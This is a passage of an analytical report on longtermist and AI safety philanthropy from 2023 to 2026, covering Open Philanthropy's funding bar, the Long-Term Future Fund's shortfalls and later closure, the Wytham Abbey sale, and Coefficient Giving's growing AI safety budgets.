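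The disadvantage of a ranking is that it shows which grants are better but not by how much. Benjamin Todd asked how much the bar had risen in expected value, suggesting perhaps two or three times. Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that he had no good answer, and that Open Philanthropy used a ranking largely because such estimates were hard to make. Open Philanthropy therefore could not say whether the projects it now refused were almost as good as those it funded or only half as good. Its global health side could be much more exact. There, it aimed for each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50.

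By the autumn of 2023 a new team was trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of longtermist grants as well. *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), a question-and-answer session on the Forum, described the team's rough calculations across different areas. The results depended heavily on assumptions such as when advanced AI would arrive, on which Open Philanthropy had no house view.

### Whether to publish the tiers

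In the highest-rated reply to the January post, a commenter called weeatquince asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole tiered list. Weeatquince wrote that funders in global health were very specific about who fell above and below the bar, and argued that publishing the list would help people starting longtermist projects aim better, let other funders fill the gaps, and let outsiders criticise the judgements. Weeatquince had experience with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and had found that uncertainty about future funding put potential founders off.

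Aleks_K objected that readers would read a tier as a rating of the whole organisation, when staff had ranked only one of its grants, and would see only a small part of the information behind the ranking. Weeatquince suggested removing the names and exact amounts. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that staff had compiled the list quickly for one purpose, and thought it would be safer to treat each ranking as accurate only to within one tier. If he was right, a grantee near the bar would have learned little from publication, because an error of one tier could move a grant between tier 4, which Open Philanthropy would fund, and tier 5, which it might fund.

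Leaders of several organisations offered to have their own tiers published, including Peter Wildeford for Rethink Priorities and Habryka for Lightcone. Jonas Vollmer offered the Atlas Fellowship's, then withdrew his comment a few days later because he did not trust the wider community to interpret the tiers correctly. Linch joked that he would volunteer any organisation he might found in future, "but only if the tier is pretty good". Under voluntary disclosure, the weakest grantees do have the least reason to take part. Belfield estimated that asking everyone would mean contacting 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to dispute their ranking first.

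Telling grantees privately would have avoided most of these problems. Sanjay suggested it and Jason agreed, but Wildeford understood that Open Philanthropy was not doing so. Karnofsky replied to three other commenters in March but did not answer this question. He told applicants that strong candidates sometimes underestimate themselves and that people should still err on the side of applying. That advice is reasonable for someone who would lose only an afternoon filling out a form, but someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know their odds.

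### Whether to spend faster

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why Open Philanthropy was planning over 20 to 50 years when many people now expected advanced AI much sooner. He suggested considering scenarios in which it spent its AI money, at least, within 5 to 10 years. Robi Rahman agreed that it made no sense to set up a 50-year stream of funding for alignment research if advanced AI would arrive in 20. Michael Dickens replied that the forecast Cirstea cited used too weak a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He thought AI would probably meet that definition well before a dangerous system existed.

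Karnofsky wrote that even if transformative AI was most likely well under 20 years away, a funder may want extra capital for a "crunch time", when the technology is close and it is much clearer what would help. A 10 to 25% chance of a later arrival is also some reason not to spend everything early. He had also looked down the ranked list and did not think the grants below the bar were good enough to justify faster spending.

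A $1 billion fund spent at the 20-year rate still holds about $620 million after ten years. If advanced AI arrives then and the funder sees it coming, this is a large reserve for the months that matter most. But Karnofsky's argument for a reserve depends on the funder getting a clear warning and being able to buy a lot of safety research at short notice, because otherwise most of the reserve does no good.

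Tristan Cook agreed with him about the crunch time, yet a model Cook had helped build supported faster spending. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) treated all AI safety funders as one and looked for the spending schedule with the best chance of a good outcome. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. Their best schedules did 2 to 39% better than a constant 4% a year, which is close to the starting rate that Karnofsky's margin implies. The gains were largest where AGI was likely to arrive around 2030. Including a final warning period, in which funders could spend much of their remaining capital, raised the best rate of spending in earlier years too.

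Cook and Corlouer published their model on 24 October 2022, and their best guess was that the available money would at first grow by 20% a year. FTX failed less than three weeks later. Slower growth lowers the spending rate the model recommends, though that rate is still higher than what funders were then spending. The model supports Cirstea's view that the January plan was cautious, but it cannot show that the projects below Open Philanthropy's bar deserved the money. Karnofsky had at least looked at those projects, although outsiders could not check his judgement.

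### Wytham Abbey

Belfield's list of the ten largest grants did not include the money for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 as a venue for conferences and retreats. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run the house. The two organisations agreed beforehand that Effective Ventures would sell it if it was not cost-effective enough.

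Max Daniel, who carried out Open Philanthropy's later evaluation, compared the running costs with three benefits. The house saved some events the cost of renting another venue, made others possible, and probably made some better or longer. He found that the running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for these benefits under its current bar, but that the benefits would "comfortably" have justified the costs under the bar from before November 2022. He thought it was a closer call whether the house might do well enough in future, but he was not optimistic enough to recommend more funding. He separately considered whether Effective Ventures should keep the building with someone else's support, and concluded that it tied up too much money that could do more good elsewhere.

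Daniel ranked public relations among his ten most important considerations but not his top three, although many people suspected that Open Philanthropy just wanted to be rid of an embarrassment. The main PR effect he considered was that some organisations might avoid holding events at the venue. He acknowledged that if the other figures had looked better, he would have spent more time on the wider damage to reputations, which might have changed his recommendation.

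Berger partly defended the original decision. The proposal had come when FTX was making huge commitments, which made money seem plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar. He did not think it a big problem that the grant later fell below the new bar. In Open Philanthropy's review, he argued that a funder whose past grants all still look good after expected funding halves "[wasn't] spending aggressively enough before". This argument is sound as far as it goes, since a funder cannot set its bar for a collapse it has no reason to expect. His account also implies that FTX had affected Open Philanthropy's decisions well before November 2022, although Open Philanthropy had no money in the exchange.

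As co-chief executive, he had not objected to the purchase, because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. He blamed himself for missing how easily people could mock an "effective altruist castle", and how much this would hurt the reputations of people who had nothing to do with the purchase. He now wanted a higher bar for grants that might look extravagant.

Effective Ventures sold the house for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). That is about a third of the two grants, though part of the grant money had paid for renovation and running costs. When Open Philanthropy's staff approved the purchase, they estimated the real cost in the low millions of dollars because they expected Effective Ventures to be able to resell the building without losing most of the investment.

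## Funding after the pause, 2023 to 2026

The pause no longer delayed anyone after January 2023, but money for small grants stayed short for the rest of the year. In July John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote on the discussion site LessWrong that grantmakers in his field had told him for years that they lacked projects and people worth funding. He thought they had begun to lack money instead "within the past month or two". He had heard this mostly by word of mouth, including a report that Lightspeed Grants, a new programme, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for.

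Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, partly funded Lightspeed, which received about 600 applications. The Nonlinear Network, from the group that had offered emergency grants in November 2022, received about 500. Lightspeed had committed about $5 million, or roughly $8,300 per application, less than a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. The application counts reflect demand for money rather than the number of good projects, and many people probably applied to both.

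One LessWrong commenter had a plausible explanation for the timing. FTX's money, and the promise of more, had drawn people into AI safety, and they stayed after it was gone. Other funders covered part of the loss over the winter, so the size of the remaining demand became clear only when the next grant rounds filled up. If this explanation is right, FTX's collapse also hurt people to whom it had never promised money, because in 2023 they were competing for grants with the people FTX had attracted.

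Some funders were growing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023, up from about $18 million in 2022. That was still much less than the $160 million the FTX Future Fund had awarded in its first six months.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The best evidence of a shortage comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, because its managers had assessed the applications they could not pay for. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its funding bar because the field had less money. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. By early 2023 the fund was receiving 90 applications a month.

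Raising the bar for grants was not enough. In the spring of 2023 the fund spent about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $993,000 left. Its managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar because the fund could not pay for them.

Many applicants had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, and wanted to continue the projects they had started there. Habryka thought their applications were urgent and better than usual. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had looked at, a much higher share than the fund was on track to support.

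In August Open Philanthropy switched from giving the fund a fixed grant to matching donations. It would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund. EA Funds said that, since the Future Fund's failure, it and Open Philanthropy had both become keener to have a grantmaker that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. They hoped that small projects would rely less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with it. Bergal, who worked for both organisations, would step down as the fund's chair.

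Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for effective altruism community growth, wrote that Open Philanthropy meant the match to give more weight to outside donors' judgement. She warned against reading it as a strong endorsement of the funds. Open Philanthropy also wanted to save money "for the projects that seem best to us". Without the match, it would probably have spent the money on other longtermist grants.

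The fund wanted to give away $1 million a month. It expected about $120,000 a month from individual donors, and the match would add $2 for every $1 they gave, bringing the total to $360,000. That left a gap of $640,000 a month, which another $213,000 a month in donations would have closed once matched.

By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Linch (2023), one of its managers, calculated that this would pay for $550,000 of grants a month over six months, leaving a gap of $450,000 a month. He reported the gap in a fairly positive update, although people sometimes cite it as a sign of crisis. He thought the fund was "no longer very funding constrained" for those six months, though it could still make good use of more money.

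In the short run, the match could make the fund more reliant on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied less than half of its income in 2022 but would supply two-thirds of the matched money under the two-to-one match. Other donors' gifts now determined how much Open Philanthropy gave. If a small donor gave a dollar less, the fund lost three dollars, and EA Funds reported that individual donations had been falling for a year, partly because of weak technology stocks and cryptocurrencies.

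The match was capped at $3.5 million. To collect all of it, the fund had to raise $1.75 million, for a total of $5.25 million. That was almost $1 million less than the $6.2 million it wanted for the six months, including its share of operating costs. Donors had used up the match by 21 December, according to EA Funds.

### Too little money or too few grantmakers

In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra responded to talk of tight funding. She wrote that AI safety was a top priority for Open Philanthropy, which aimed to spend more on it and could think of many projects it would be excited to fund. But all three of its teams working on AI were "quite understaffed". She was the only person focused mainly on grants for technical research, and she had no team yet.

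She spent her first months on applicants stranded by FTX's collapse, most of them academics who led research groups. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and looking at proposals that Open Philanthropy's advisers had referred to her. She chose not to open a call for applications because she could not have kept up with the replies. So someone who wanted to start a technical research group and knew none of those advisers was in much the same position in the autumn of 2023 as during the pause.

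Career changers had a better chance of funding, because Zabel's team handled most grants for learning new skills and did run open calls. Cotra also explained that Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or retrain.

Cotra's account deserves more weight than Wentworth's on Open Philanthropy, because she was describing her own job and he was passing on what he had heard. But her account does not refute his, because other funders had a different problem. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund had picked out good applications but lacked the money to fund them.

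Another LessWrong commenter doubted that staff time was the only constraint, even at Open Philanthropy. It had publicly raised its funding bar because less money was available, and the commenter thought a funder short of money would do this. Zabel's remarks about the match support that view. Open Philanthropy could have closed the Long-Term Future Fund's gap with one more grant of a few million dollars, which would have taken little staff time because the fund's managers assessed the grants. It chose not to because it wanted the fund to be independent and had other uses for the money.

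A shortage of grantmakers is also worse for individuals than for organisations. By one count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, with a median of $239,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, with a median of $19,000. If assessing any grant takes 20 hours, a grantmaker moves about $12,000 an hour with grants at Open Philanthropy's median and $950 an hour with grants at the Long-Term Future Fund's. A grantmaker with a large budget and too little time will tend to look at large requests first, even if small ones do more good per dollar.

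### "Too slow"

By March 2024 Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half of what they lost in 2022. It decided to keep its higher bar for grants on global catastrophic risks, its new name for the longtermist areas, rather than use the recovery to lower the bar. It aimed to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years, provided it found enough good grants. It wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX years.

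The plan relied on growth in the field. Open Philanthropy estimated that the set of opportunities above its bar had been growing by around 50% a year, but preliminary evidence suggested that growth was slowing. If it stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move money to other work, and it had not decided which. Spending on catastrophic risks had not yet risen much in 2023. According to the review, most of that year's expansion was in staffing, and Berger thought that even hiring had been too slow.

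Later in 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it would also set a higher bar for grants that required attention from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, which had limited capacity to consider them. Other funders could therefore expect to find stronger projects among those Open Philanthropy had passed over.

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. A year after the decision to keep the higher bar, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that this rate of spending was "too slow" and that the organisation was "now playing catchup". He gave two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and its search for an experienced technical specialist from outside had failed. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and had not adjusted quickly enough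 as better AI models made the research more useful.

Neither reason is related to the pause, which had ended two years earlier. The second reason is harder to separate from the higher bar, because a grantmaker who expects little from a kind of research will judge fewer proposals in that area good enough to fund.

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety proposals, with at least $40 million to give away over a few months. Cotra had been unable to run this kind of call. Peter Favaloro had taken over her grantmaking in late 2024 and built up a team, and Open Philanthropy changed its approval process for the call so that the team could move faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped raise its technical AI safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

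That $157 million went to more than 200 grants, so the average was a little under $800,000. With grants that large, most of the money must have gone to teams and institutions, so an independent researcher looking for $40,000 could not assume that funding had become three times easier to get.

Berger also left open whether to advise Moskovitz and Tuna to spend significantly faster as advanced AI seemed to get closer. Cirstea had asked a similar question in a comment on the announcement that ended the pause. Berger's answer now depended a good deal on whether his staff could find enough cost-effective projects that could use the money quickly.

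### Paying people to change career

Open Philanthropy made its grants to individuals mainly through the early-career programme it had launched in 2020. In 2023 it renamed the programme and explicitly opened it to people later in their careers. *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition* also clarified that the money could pay for independent study, unpaid internships or a few months of exploring options. One example of a suitable applicant was a physics PhD who wanted six months to learn machine learning and try some interpretability projects.

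Open Philanthropy recorded an average of around $2.2 million a year in such grants from 2022 to 2024, about a twentieth of what it gave to technical AI safety in 2024.

When someone recommended the programme in an online discussion, a commenter advised against making a large career change because of Open Philanthropy's money, and urged anyone who did to be very cautious: "don't quit your job because of a promise of 1 year of funding". This is sound advice for someone whose plan needs a second grant. The SERI MATS graduates of 2023, for example, had done well in a respected programme, and many of them then applied to a fund with a month's money left. The advice matters less for someone whose grant pays for a complete step, such as a master's degree that would also help them get an ordinary job.

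A grant let Alexandra Souly resign as a software engineer at Microsoft and take a master's in machine learning at University College London. She later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests the safeguards of advanced models. Bryce Cai received support to spend three to six months moving into AI safety. During that time he was offered an internship in biosecurity at the organisation where he now works full time. He estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Coefficient Giving chose both as examples for its website, so their cases are weak evidence of how often these grants succeed.

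The programme's rules make the commenter's warning more pressing. The programme is aimed at people who could not find enough money elsewhere, and it may reject a promising applicant who has equivalent support. Its preferred applicants are therefore likely to have less to fall back on if a plan fails.

The programme that Open Philanthropy started was still open in July 2026, with no closing date. Applicants had to submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each. For several weeks from May, Coefficient Giving staff assessed applications with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and had begun to make its own career-transition grants. Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions.

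### New donors

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to show that it now worked for many donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that it could work for others because she and Moskovitz were close to giving at the rate needed to spend their fortune as they intended. In 2025 the organisation directed more than $1 billion, its highest total so far. Over $200 million of this, roughly a fifth, came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, up from about 15% the year before.

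In 2024 Open Philanthropy promised that before the end of 2026 it would revisit how it divided money between catastrophic risks and global health. By early December 2026 it seems not to have publicly announced a new division or a new funding bar for catastrophic risks. But on 23 July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. The 2024 plan had been $100 million a year. It called the increase a one-off surge and explained that it expected much more giving in future, from Good Ventures and others.

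Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Grantmakers' time was still scarce, and he would rather have them help create new organisations that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028 than give more to existing ones. By September the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

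The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has rough estimates of what each funder gives to AI safety. These are the five that gave most in 2025 or expected to give most in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
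| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. The 2026 figure assumes that it gives $1 billion to AI safety. The true share may be lower, because if the organisation gives $2 billion in all and half goes to GiveWell, that would leave nothing for biosecurity, farm animals or anything else. At $600 million for AI safety, its share would be about 43%. On the other hand, some of the other funders pass on money from Coefficient Giving or from Moskovitz himself, and the figure for Longview assumes that the second half of the year matches the first. The field probably depends a good deal less on one funder than it did in 2023, but one couple's fortune still pays for a very large part of it.

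Smith reported that planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create an estimated $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much of it would reach Coefficient Giving. Having more donors would protect grantees if one donor failed or changed its mind. It would protect them less against a fall in the value of AI companies, which could shrink many of these fortunes at once, much as falling technology stocks and FTX's failure shrank donors' fortunes in 2022.

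Individuals cannot apply for some of the new money. The *Bulletin* lists no open application process for the OpenAI Foundation or Macroscopic. In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had specialised in small grants, decided to step back and wind it up. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total.

This time the fund still had about $3.7 million and was not short of money. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers now ran large programmes for technical research and career changes, and that he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, had also been legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

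About three-quarters of the balance is to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by Habryka's organisation. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to trust. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $30,000 project, a donor with $10 million in the round would pay $20,000 and one with $5 million would pay $10,000. The plan for the first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. A commenter pointed out that because the field was so small, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

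The remaining quarter went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and about $1 million. It typically makes grants below $150,000 and accepts applications from individuals at any time, but it supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reported that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, so small donors have fewer pooled funds for catastrophic risks to choose from.

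EA Funds acknowledged that applicants who cannot get money in time may have to choose a safer job or a PhD, and made quick answers one of the new fund's main aims. But it did not promise a response time, and it warned that the first few months would be slower.
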